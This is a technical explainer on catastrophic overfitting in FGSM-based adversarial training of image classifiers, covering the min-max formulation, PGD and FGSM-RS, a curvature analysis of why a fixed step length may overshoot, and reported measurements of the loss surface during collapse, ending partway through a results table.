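# Why a fixed FGSM step may cause catastrophic overfitting, and methods that adapt the step

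## FGSM training and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training aims to make a neural network resistant to deliberately altered inputs. The network trains on images that an attack has just modified to raise its error, instead of the original images. Of the attacks in common use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs the least computation, because it computes the whole modification from a single gradient. Training with FGSM can go well for many passes through the data and then fail within one pass. The network still classifies FGSM images correctly, but a stronger attack now fools it on nearly every image. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, and one explanation attributes it to the fixed distance by which FGSM moves every input.

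### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from a natural one but that a trained model gets wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record, which changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave it. Random noise does far less damage even when it is much larger, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Adversarial changes do more damage because they are coordinated. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. A small color image has about three thousand pixel values, so a negligible change to each can add up to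 a large change in the sum.

To study such attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the most that any pixel value may change. Most of the experiments in this literature use CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Within that budget, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

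$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, θ the network's weights, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The condition under the max keeps every entry of δ between −ε and +ε. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that gives the highest loss with the weights fixed. The outer problem is then to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

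The formulation is appealing because if the inner maximum is small for an image, the loss on that image stays small under every permitted perturbation. But finding the exact maximum for a deep network is computationally intractable, so every practical method uses an attack to approximate it. When the attack returns a perturbation much weaker than the worst one available, the outer step lowers the loss at that weaker perturbation instead of the maximum loss.

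### One step or several

FGSM replaces the loss by its linear approximation around x. To first order, a perturbation raises the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of gradient times change. Since no change may exceed ε, the largest sum comes from moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; \theta)\big)$$

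Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this is exactly the most damaging perturbation for logistic regression. For a deep network, it is a good approximation only if the gradient stays about the same from x to x + δ.

Suppose an image has three pixels with gray levels (120, 64, 200), the budget is 8 levels per pixel, and the loss gradient is (0.020, −0.005, 0.001) per level. The gradient's signs are (+, −, +), so FGSM adds the perturbation (+8, −8, +8), which gives the attacked image (128, 56, 208). The predicted rise in loss is 8 × (0.020 + 0.005 + 0.001) = 0.208. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is twenty times smaller, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient. The predicted rise is proportional to the length of the step, so moving each pixel by 4 levels would give 0.104. Because a longer step always gives a larger predicted rise, FGSM takes a full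 step, one whose length equals the whole budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^{t}, y; \theta)\big)\Big)$$

The projection Π clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. With α = 2 levels, the first step would change the three-pixel image to (122, 62, 202). If the gradient for the third pixel has become negative at that point, the second step returns the pixel to 200, whereas FGSM would already have moved it to 208.

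The corrections take a lot of computation because each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Training with N-step PGD computes N gradients to build the perturbation and one more to update the weights, while FGSM training computes two in total. For seven steps, the ratio is eight to two. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports times close to this ratio, with 105 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for PGD-7 and 25 for FGSM. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) used a common training recipe of 100 epochs and reports 1,996 seconds for FGSM training and 6,954 for PGD training.

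A third attack keeps the single step but starts it from random noise. FGSM with a random start, or FGSM-RS, draws a noise value η for each pixel uniformly from the budget, computes the gradient at the noisy image, steps, and clips:

$$\eta \sim \mathcal{U}\big([-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^d\big), \qquad \delta_{\mathrm{FGSM\text{-}RS}} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d}\Big[\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta, y; \theta)\big)\Big]$$

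The step size α may now differ from the budget; Wong and colleagues recommend 10/255 for a budget of 8/255. Suppose the noise on the three pixels is (−3, 5, 1) and the gradient signs are as before. Adding the step to the noise gives (7, −5, 11), which is clipped to (7, −5, 8), so only one pixel ends up at the edge of the budget.

These attacks are used for testing as well as training, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, is therefore always specific to the attack used. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even PGD can overstate robustness considerably, and gave its fixed step size as one of two reasons (the other was the usual loss function). They proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: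 two versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, another gradient-based attack, and one that only queries the model, without using gradients. It has no settings to tune for each new defense. On more than 50 published models, it nearly always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, with a reduction of more than 10% for 13 of them. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack results can be sizable for FGSM training too. Pan and Yao report 43.0% under PGD-10 and 37.3% under AutoAttack for the best checkpoints from FGSM training on CIFAR-10.

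### How FGSM training failed and came back

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM and trained a network with it in the same paper. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this training reduced the network's error on FGSM examples, the same kind of attack it had trained on, from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Kurakin and colleagues applied single-step adversarial training to the much larger ImageNet dataset. They used a variant of FGSM that pushes an image toward the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With a budget of 16 gray levels, the trained network kept 73.9% accuracy against this single-step attack but only 1.5% against an iterated version of it, compared with 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training. They also found that networks trained on FGSM itself classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and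 they suspected that the resulting perturbation is so simple and regular that it reveals the label.

Mądry and colleagues found the same weakness on smaller data sets. Their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD at large budgets. FGSM did well enough at small budgets, because the loss was often close to linear over such a short distance. Their PGD-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step attack with a budget of 8/255, and PGD became the standard method for adversarial training.

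What had gone wrong? Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, observed that the loss on FGSM images can be low for two quite different reasons. Perhaps no perturbation within the budget does much harm, which is the aim. Or perhaps harmful perturbations exist and FGSM misses them:

$$\ell(x+\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}},\, y;\, \theta) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

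FGSM takes its direction from the network's own gradient, so a weight update can lower the training loss by weakening the attack. "Ensemble Adversarial Training" calls this outcome a degenerate minimum and reports signs of it in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. It measured the cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.02 in that network and 0.13 in an ordinarily trained one.

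FGSM training had a poor reputation until 2020, when Wong and colleagues restored it by starting each step from random noise instead of zero. They had noticed that "free" adversarial training, a scheme that needs less compute, produced robust networks even though it also took full FGSM steps. One difference was that it started each step from the previous perturbation, and they guessed that any nonzero starting point would work. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training ended at 0.00% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, while their version, FGSM-RS, reached 46.06% with a step of 10/255. PGD-7 training, sped up by the same engineering techniques, reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM-RS.

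Tramèr and colleagues had already used a random start, with a narrower range of noise and a shorter step. When Wong and colleagues retrained that version on MNIST with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have done well while others failed almost completely. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

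They also examined the failed runs. PGD accuracy had risen to a respectable level and then dropped to 0% within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting, and suggested testing the network on a single batch of training images with a five-step PGD attack and stopping training as soon as accuracy fell. With this precaution, plain FGSM training produced a network with 38.86% robust accuracy. Earlier researchers who looked only at the end of a run may have missed the late collapse and concluded that the method never worked.

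### The collapse at epoch 23

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) describe a collapse that has become a standard example of catastrophic overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using full FGSM steps of 8/255 with no random start. Training showed no sign of trouble until about epoch 23, when test accuracy was 40.1% under PGD and 43.5% under FGSM. Up to then, the average loss on test images under PGD had never exceeded that under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM's single step produced perturbations almost as harmful as those produced by PGD's many steps.

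PGD accuracy then fell to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy jumped to 86.7%. Measuring accuracy only against FGSM, the attack used in training, would have made the network look twice as robust as before.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured how quickly the collapse happens by repeating plain FGSM training under the conditions of the FastAT Benchmark. PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. Weights saved every 25 batches showed that the fall took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. In a series of checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% over a single interval while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, so clean accuracy gives no warning. A weak multi-step attack can also miss the collapse. Robust accuracy measured with three steps of 2/255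 climbed to 86% while accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed.

### Other kinds of overfitting

The name "catastrophic overfitting" can mislead, because the network overfits to one attack rather than to its training images. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on the images it trained on and worse on new ones. Catastrophic overfitting is visible even on the training images when they are attacked with PGD, but testing on more training images attacked with FGSM would not reveal it.

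Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting because it also lowers robust accuracy as training continues. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) described it in networks trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10, the error on test images under PGD reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Training and testing use the same attack, so the gap is between performance on training images and on new ones. Robust accuracy declines over many epochs and stays far above zero.

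Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting can also occur separately. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM-RS and a step of 7/255, catastrophic overfitting did not occur, yet the error under PGD still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned and saw no collapse in up to 200 epochs, but robustness on test images was slightly worse when training ran beyond 30 epochs. The two problems may still have a common element. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) connects both to the loss of features that several classes share, which is gradual in robust overfitting and almost complete after a collapse. This describes what the network loses more than it explains why single-step training causes such an abrupt loss.

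### The length of the step as a suspect

FGSM takes the direction of its perturbation from the gradient and the length from the budget, so the length stays fixed while the direction changes with every image and every weight update.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, argue that the step's fixed length is responsible, because the network trains only on full steps and never on shorter perturbations in the same direction. In the three-pixel example, a network could learn to classify (128, 56, 208) correctly and still get the halfway image (124, 60, 204) wrong. FGSM would never produce that halfway image, but PGD might find it. Such an error is possible only because the loss can be curved, whereas FGSM chooses the full step by treating the loss as linear.

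As early as 2016, Kurakin and colleagues remarked that training with a fixed ε made their networks robust only to that ε, and they recommended drawing ε at random for each training image. Their method did not produce robustness to iterated attacks, so randomly varying the step length was not enough in that setting, although they used a different single-step attack and mixed in clean images. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, return to the idea under the name "epsilon overfitting" and attribute part of the problem to a lack of variety in direction. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, consider a systematic explanation still missing and propose one that does not involve step length.

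The fixed length of the FGSM step may cause catastrophic overfitting, and a step that adapts to the image or to the current state of the network might prevent it. Even if an adaptive step did prevent it, that alone would not show that the fixed length was a cause. An adaptive method may also shorten the average step or add noise, and either change could explain why the network stays robust.

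## When the full step raises the loss most: the mathematics

Whether the full step is too long for an image depends on how the loss changes between the image and the end of the step. Let g be the input gradient and p the vector of its signs. An FGSM step of length α moves the image from x to x + αp, and the full step ends at x + εp. Along this straight path, the loss depends only on α. According to the explanation based on step length, the loss peaks at the end of the path while training goes well, and before the end once the network starts to fail.

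### A constant gradient

Suppose the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by exactly gᵀδ, the sum over all pixels of gradient times change, and this sum has an upper limit:

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\;=\;g^\top\delta\;\le\;\sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i|\;\le\;\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|\;=\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The FGSM perturbation εp satisfies both inequalities with equality, so it raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, the most any permitted perturbation can. Here ‖g‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the three-pixel example it was 0.026 per gray level.

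The full FGSM step can raise the loss most even when the gradient is not constant. In logistic regression the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where y is +1 or −1 and the margin m = y(wᵀx + b) is positive for a correct prediction. The gradient changes in size as the image moves, so the rise in loss differs from ε‖g‖₁. But the loss always rises as the margin falls, and the full step lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the most that the budget permits. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues could call FGSM exact for that model. More generally, the full step is optimal if no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere within the budget, because every pixel should then move as far as it can in its original direction.

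Kim and colleagues also derive the gain ε‖g‖₁ for a linear loss. They observe that the loss surface becomes highly curved during catastrophic overfitting and conclude that ε is then "no longer the strongest adversarial step size" in the FGSM direction. They rule out the direction itself as the cause. Their evidence is a set of images that the network classifies correctly after a full step but misclassifies after a shorter one.

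If the network misclassifies an image at a shorter step but classifies it correctly at the full step, the loss must be higher at the shorter step when there are only two classes, but not necessarily when there are ten. Halfway along the path, the network might give the correct class a probability of 45% and another class 50%. At the end, it might give the correct class only 30% but every other class even less. The loss is then higher at the end, even though the network is right there, because the correct class has a lower probability. A claim about the strongest step therefore needs an argument about the loss itself. Showing that the loss surface is curved is not enough either, because it can curve upward.

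### Adding the curvature

The next term in the approximation involves the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of pixels. Since gᵀp equals ‖g‖₁, the loss along the path is approximately

$$\ell(x+\alpha p)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,p^\top H p$$

The number pᵀHp is the curvature along the attack direction, the rate at which the slope changes as the image moves. The slope is ‖g‖₁ at the start and ‖g‖₁ + α pᵀHp after a step of length α. If the curvature is negative, the slope shrinks to zero at

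$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\|g\|_1}{-\,p^\top H p}$$

and the loss falls from there on. The best permitted step is then α* or ε, whichever is smaller. If the curvature is zero or positive, the loss keeps rising and the largest permitted step is best. Teymourian and colleagues derive this rule in an appendix. It makes the claim of Kim and colleagues precise: the full step is too long when the curvature is negative and larger in size than ‖g‖₁/ε.

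For an image with ‖g‖₁ = 20 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a full step at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314) would raise a linear loss by 20 × 0.0314 = 0.63. With a curvature of −400, the best step is 20/400 = 0.05. This exceeds the budget, so the full step is the best one allowed, although curvature reduces its gain to 0.43. With a curvature of −2000, the best step is 0.01, about 2.5 gray levels, and raises the loss by 0.10. The full step is about three times as long and lowers the loss by about 0.36, because curvature subtracts 0.98 from the linear gain of 0.63.

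| Curvature pᵀHp | Peak of the loss, α* | Change in loss at the best permitted step | Change in loss at the full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| +400 | none | +0.82 | +0.82 |
| 0 | none | +0.63 | +0.63 |
| −400 | 0.05 (12.8/255) | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| −1000 | 0.02 (5.1/255) | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| −2000 | 0.01 (2.5/255) | +0.10 | −0.36 |

The full step becomes too long at a curvature of about −640. The linear gain is proportional to the step and the curvature term to the step's square, so halving the step halves the gain but cuts the curvature term to a quarter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use this to argue that FGSM's linear approximation works better for shorter perturbations.

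Curvature also affects robustness independently of overshooting. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) uses a quadratic approximation to bound the smallest perturbation, in ℓ2 length, that changes a network's prediction. The bounds shrink as the Hessian's largest eigenvalue grows, so strong upward curvature goes with low robustness. Upward curvature makes the loss rise faster than the gradient predicts, which makes the network easier to fool and leaves the full step as the best choice. Downward curvature along p weakens the attack, so the network looks more robust than it is. Describing the loss surface only as "highly curved" does not distinguish between these two cases.

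### Steps that lower the loss

When the curvature is negative, the change in loss after a step of length α can be written as

$$\alpha\,\|g\|_1\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha^{*}}\right)$$

The curve is a parabola, symmetric about its peak at α*, so the loss returns to its clean value at 2α*. The full step therefore lowers the loss below its clean value when ε is greater than 2α*. In the example, this happens when the curvature is below about −1275.

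Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call such points abnormal adversarial examples: training images whose loss falls although the attack was meant to raise it. They study attacks with a random start, and their definition compares the loss after the step with the loss at the noisy starting point x + η:

$$\ell(x+\eta)\;>\;\ell(x+\eta+\delta)$$

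Here δ is the FGSM step without the noise η. For plain FGSM, η is zero, so we compare the loss after the step with the loss on the clean image. With a random start, the rule ε > 2α* becomes α > 2α*, where α is the step size and α* depends on the gradient and curvature at x + η. An abnormal example can then have a higher loss than the clean image if the noise had already raised the loss.

In a network that Lin and colleagues trained using FGSM-RS with a budget of 16/255, a few abnormal examples appeared well before the collapse. Their number rose 19-fold in the ninth epoch, when robust accuracy fell to nearly zero within 18 batches, and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the tenth. These counts understate how often the step overshoots. With a curvature of −1000 in the table, the full step goes well past the peak but still raises the loss, so the example counts as normal.

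The formula also shows that a single-step attack can be weak either because the gradient is small or because the peak is close to the image. Tramèr and colleagues measured the gradient of the ImageNet network in which they had found signs of a degenerate minimum. Its average norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinarily trained network (they do not specify which norm). The loss was steeper at the images than in the ordinary network, so a small gradient could not explain the weak attack, and their plots showed sharp curvature close to the images.

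### Two gradients in place of a Hessian

The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 rows and columns, or more than nine million entries, but the best step depends on only one number computed from it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid computing the full matrix by comparing gradients at two nearby points, and the same idea works along the FGSM path. Take a trial step of length α and let g′ be the gradient at x + αp. To first order, g′ = g + αHp. Taking the product of both sides with p gives

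$$p^\top g'=\|g\|_1+\alpha\,p^\top H p$$

Solving for the curvature and substituting it into the formula for the best step gives the result of Teymourian and colleagues:

$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

The ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ compares the slope at the end of the trial step with the slope at the start. A ratio of 1 means that the slope has not changed, as for a linear loss. If the ratio is between 0 and 1, the loss is still rising, but more slowly, and the peak lies further on. If the ratio is above 1, the curvature is positive and the formula gives a negative number, which has to be replaced by the largest permitted step. A negative ratio means that the step has passed the peak, and below −1 the example is abnormal. With a curvature of −2000 in the worked example, the ratio after a full step is −2.14, and the formula gives 0.0314/3.14 = 0.01, as before.

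If the ratio is negative, the loss was falling at the end of the step, so a slightly shorter step would have given a higher loss. This is true whatever the shape of the loss along the step. The quadratic approximation is needed only to estimate how much shorter the step should be.

The second gradient takes very little extra computation. FGSM training already runs a backward pass at the attacked image to update the weights, and extending that pass to the input produces g′. SORA, the training method of Teymourian and colleagues, uses gradients obtained this way but puts a constant in place of α in the numerator, so its step generally differs from α* even when the loss is exactly quadratic.

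### Wrong length and wrong direction

Curvature can make FGSM fail in two ways. The step may be too long, or the signs in p may stop matching those of the gradient as the image moves. A better step size corrects only the first problem.

In the three-pixel example, the gradient was (0.020, −0.005, 0.001) per gray level. Suppose the third pixel's gradient drops by 0.001 for each level the pixel moves up, while the other two stay constant. Along the FGSM path, the curvature is then −0.001 and the loss peaks at 0.026/0.001 = 26 levels, outside the budget of 8. The full step is therefore the best FGSM step, and raises the loss by 0.176. The perturbation (+8, −8, +1), which moves the third pixel by only one level, raises the loss by 0.2005. FGSM can't produce this perturbation with any α, because it moves all three pixels equally far. PGD with steps of two levels comes close, raising the loss by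 0.200 after four steps, because the third pixel moves back and forth between 200 and 202 while the other two continue to the edge of the budget.

In the opposite case, every entry of the gradient shrinks at the same relative rate as the image moves along p, so all the entries reach zero together at α*. If the loss also curves downward in every other direction, no perturbation raises the loss more than the shorter step. Real networks presumably fall between these two extremes.

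The two errors call for different measurements. The ratio pᵀg′/‖g‖₁ describes the slope along the path and hence the length. Teymourian and colleagues also study the cosine between g and g′, and show that for small steps

$$1-\cos(g,g')\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hp)_{\perp g}\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2}$$

The numerator contains only the part of Hp perpendicular to g. The cosine drops below 1 only if the gradient turns, not if it just shrinks, so a low cosine indicates an error in direction. The cosine doesn't separate turning from shrinking perfectly, because p and g point in somewhat different directions.

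There is evidence that the step's direction matters as well as its length. Pan measured the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD-10. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over the 100 batches in which robustness collapsed, and had begun to decline 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. If the step had only been too long, PGD would have returned a shorter perturbation in the same direction, and the cosine would have stayed near 1. This counts against an explanation based on length alone, although the step could have become too long even earlier and caused the direction to change.

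A shorter step can limit the harm from a wrong direction because fewer gradient entries change sign over a shorter distance. However, it also weakens the attack and leaves the rest of the perturbation budget unexplored.

### Networks made of linear pieces

For most of the networks in these experiments, the derivation has a basic difficulty. They use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero. Such a network is piecewise linear. As *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) explains, the logits (the class scores before their conversion to probabilities) are linear functions of the input around almost any given image. The loss still curves, because the conversion to probabilities and the logarithm are not linear. If logit k changes at the rate aₖ along p,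 and the network gives class k the probability qₖ, then

$$p^\top H p=\sum_k q_k a_k^2-\Big(\sum_k q_k a_k\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the rates aₖ under the network's own probabilities, so it is never negative. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) prove more generally in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that, for ReLU networks with cross-entropy loss, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at almost every input. Taken literally, the rule for the best step would then always give the full step.

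The loss can still peak partway along the path, because the gradient jumps wherever the path crosses from one linear piece to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly compare gradients a finite distance apart, because the exact Hessian may reflect only very local behavior. In the argument about FGSM, negative curvature therefore has to mean that the average change of slope over a finite distance, (pᵀg′ − ‖g‖₁)/α, is negative. For a ReLU network, comparing two gradients does more than save computation, because the exact Hessian would give the wrong answer.

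The result now depends on the length of the trial step. Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 20 over the first 0.01 of the path and then falls just as steeply. A full trial step of 8/255 gives a ratio of −1 and an estimated best step of ε/2, about 0.016, although the peak is at 0.01. A trial step of 0.005 ends before the slope changes, so it gives a ratio of 1, which does not indicate a peak.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether the linear approximation of ReLU networks gets worse with distance, as the smooth theory predicts. They took perturbations of 512 CIFAR-10 test images and set varying fractions of the entries to zero, which changed the ℓ2 length but kept the largest pixel change at 8/255. The approximation error depended strongly on the ℓ2 length, in both an ordinarily trained and a PGD-trained ResNet-18, and was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones.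 Many small jumps in the gradient appear to add up to something like curvature. But the experiment measured only the absolute error, so it doesn't show whether the loss rises faster or more slowly than the linear approximation predicts.

A quadratic is also too simple to describe the loss of a collapsed network. Teymourian and colleagues varied the length of the FGSM step on such a network and found low accuracy at 2/255 and −6/255, but high accuracy at 6/255 and −2/255. A minus sign means a step against the gradient's signs. A parabola that peaks at a small positive step falls steadily on the negative side, so it cannot explain the low accuracy at −6/255. The loss also cannot be negative, so the drop of 0.36 in the worked example is possible only if the clean loss was at least 0.36, which means that the network gave the correct class a probability of at most 70%. For an image that the network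 classifies correctly with near certainty, a parabola this steep would predict a negative loss before the end of the step.

### The feedback hypothesis

The formulas describe when FGSM is a poor attack on a given network, but they do not explain why training turns a network that FGSM attacks well into one that it attacks badly. The degenerate minimum described by Tramèr and colleagues shows that a flexible enough network can have a low training loss and no robustness, but not how training reaches that minimum.

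Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed and does not account for how the next one will differ. This is an obstacle to the idea that gradient descent weakens the attack because doing so lowers the training loss. *ZeroGrad* (2021) also considers how the perturbation changes after a weight update, and suggests that clipping the updates might prevent catastrophic overfitting by keeping this change small.

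An update can still weaken the next attack as a side effect. Rearranging the quadratic approximation for the full step gives

$$p^\top H p\;\approx\;\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ell(x+\varepsilon p)-\ell(x)-\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1\Big)$$

Suppose an update lowers the loss at x + εp by 0.1 but leaves the clean loss and the gradient at x unchanged. With ε = 8/255, the curvature then falls by about 200. In the worked example, where the curvature starts at −400, lowering the loss at x + εp by a total of 0.12 is enough to bring the peak inside the budget. Successful training also lowers this loss, but it can do so by reducing the gradient, which flattens the whole path. The outcome depends on whether the network flattens the path or only bends its far end downward, but FGSM training does not check the loss between x and x + εp.

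The proposed feedback loop starts with this kind of bending. On some images, the full step overshoots the peak and produces a weak example. Training on that example further lowers the loss at the far end of the path, where it was already low, but doesn't directly lower it at the peak. The loss then curves more along the path, so later steps overshoot by more and on more images.

Parts of this idea are older than the term "catastrophic overfitting". *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) attributes degenerate minima to perturbations whose length stays fixed while the distance between an image and the decision boundary changes during training. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), FGSM-RS with a large step may reduce the loss only near the edge of the budget while the loss inside it rises. In the paper's experiment, which used a step of 14/255 to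 provoke a collapse, the loss for the group of images that failed first was highest in the middle of the budget. Lin and colleagues describe a "vicious circle" between abnormal examples and a distorted classifier, and Teymourian and colleagues also hold that training on abnormal examples worsens the distortion.

Lin and colleagues also tried to break the circle by leaving abnormal examples out of training. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The delay fits the idea that these examples speed up the process, and Lin and colleagues argue that the collapse still happened because removing them does not make the classifier smoother. Another possible reason is that their filter removes only examples whose step is longer than 2α*, so examples that overshoot the peak but still raise the loss stay in the training data. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen without any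 overshooting.

Lin and colleagues' argument from timing is weaker. The attack's effect on the logits grew sharply for abnormal examples one epoch before it did for normal ones, and they infer that the abnormal examples are the main cause of the distortion. But an example counts as abnormal only if the loss around it is already distorted, so we would expect the distortion to appear around abnormal examples first even if something else caused it.

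Pan proposes instead that the weights drift toward the collapsed state because the training loss hardly changes along the way. Pan took 12 pairs of checkpoints around a collapse, each consisting of the current weights and a running average of past weights, and moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% along these lines, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5% and ended no lower. If training followed the feedback loop because it lowered the loss on FGSM images, we would expect the training loss to fall at least slightly. However, Pan's theory assumes that the drift has no consistent direction, and Pan concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used in these measurements. The drift may therefore be caused by a force that pushes the weights in a consistent direction, such as the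 feedback loop.

If the hypothesis is right, the average curvature along the attack direction should become strongly negative before robustness falls, and training on a point closer to where the loss peaks should prevent the collapse even if the attack direction stays the same. A collapse in a network where the full step still gave the highest loss along the path would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

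## Measurements of the loss surface while robustness collapses

Several groups have measured the loss surface during a collapse, which helps test the order of events that the feedback hypothesis predicts. Measurements taken once per epoch can compare the network before and after a collapse, but the collapse is usually too fast for them to show which change came first. Finding the order requires measurements every few batches, where a batch is the group of images used for one weight update.

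### Errors partway along the path

Kim and colleagues introduced a measure they call distortion. They take the images that a network classifies correctly at both ends of the FGSM path, and compute the share of them that it gets wrong somewhere in between:

$$d=\frac{|S_D\cap S_N|}{|S_N|}$$

S_N is the set of images that the network classifies correctly both without a perturbation and after the full step. S_D is the subset of S_N that the network misclassifies at x + kεp for at least one k between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues tested 100 points on each path. If a network classifies 60 images correctly at both ends and misclassifies 15 of them somewhere in between, the distortion is 15/60, or 25%.

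During 200 epochs of FGSM-RS training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, distortion on the training batches first appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD-7 accuracy dropped sharply. Distortion was absent from epoch 45 to epoch 72, and the network regained its robustness. Distortion then returned, PGD-7 accuracy collapsed again, and the network never recovered. Two networks trained with multi-step attacks, one with two-step PGD and the other with TRADES, had no distortion at any time. TRADES penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images.

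Kim and colleagues also took measurements at every batch around the start of the second collapse. About 240 batches into the epoch, PGD-7 accuracy began to fall rapidly, and distortion rose. The average squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier value, so the gradients were about six times as large.

In the quadratic approximation, the peak moves closer to the image only if the curvature grows by a larger factor than the slope. If the slope became six times steeper and the curvature stayed the same, the peak would be six times as far from the image. Larger gradients alone therefore don't show that the step is too long.

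The average size of the PGD-7 perturbations shrank at the same time. Kim and colleagues infer that perturbations smaller than the budget had become enough to fool the network. Unstable gradient signs may also explain the shrinkage. PGD-7 moved each pixel two gray levels per step, so a pixel whose gradient kept changing sign would move back and forth and end near its starting value.

### One network, many step lengths

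Teymourian and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. The table compares its CIFAR-10 accuracy with that of a network trained with PGD-10. Both are PreAct ResNet-18 networks, and the PGD columns give accuracy under PGD with the same budget.

| Test budget | Collapsed network, FGSM | Collapsed network, PGD | PGD-trained network, FGSM | PGD-trained network, PGD |
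|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
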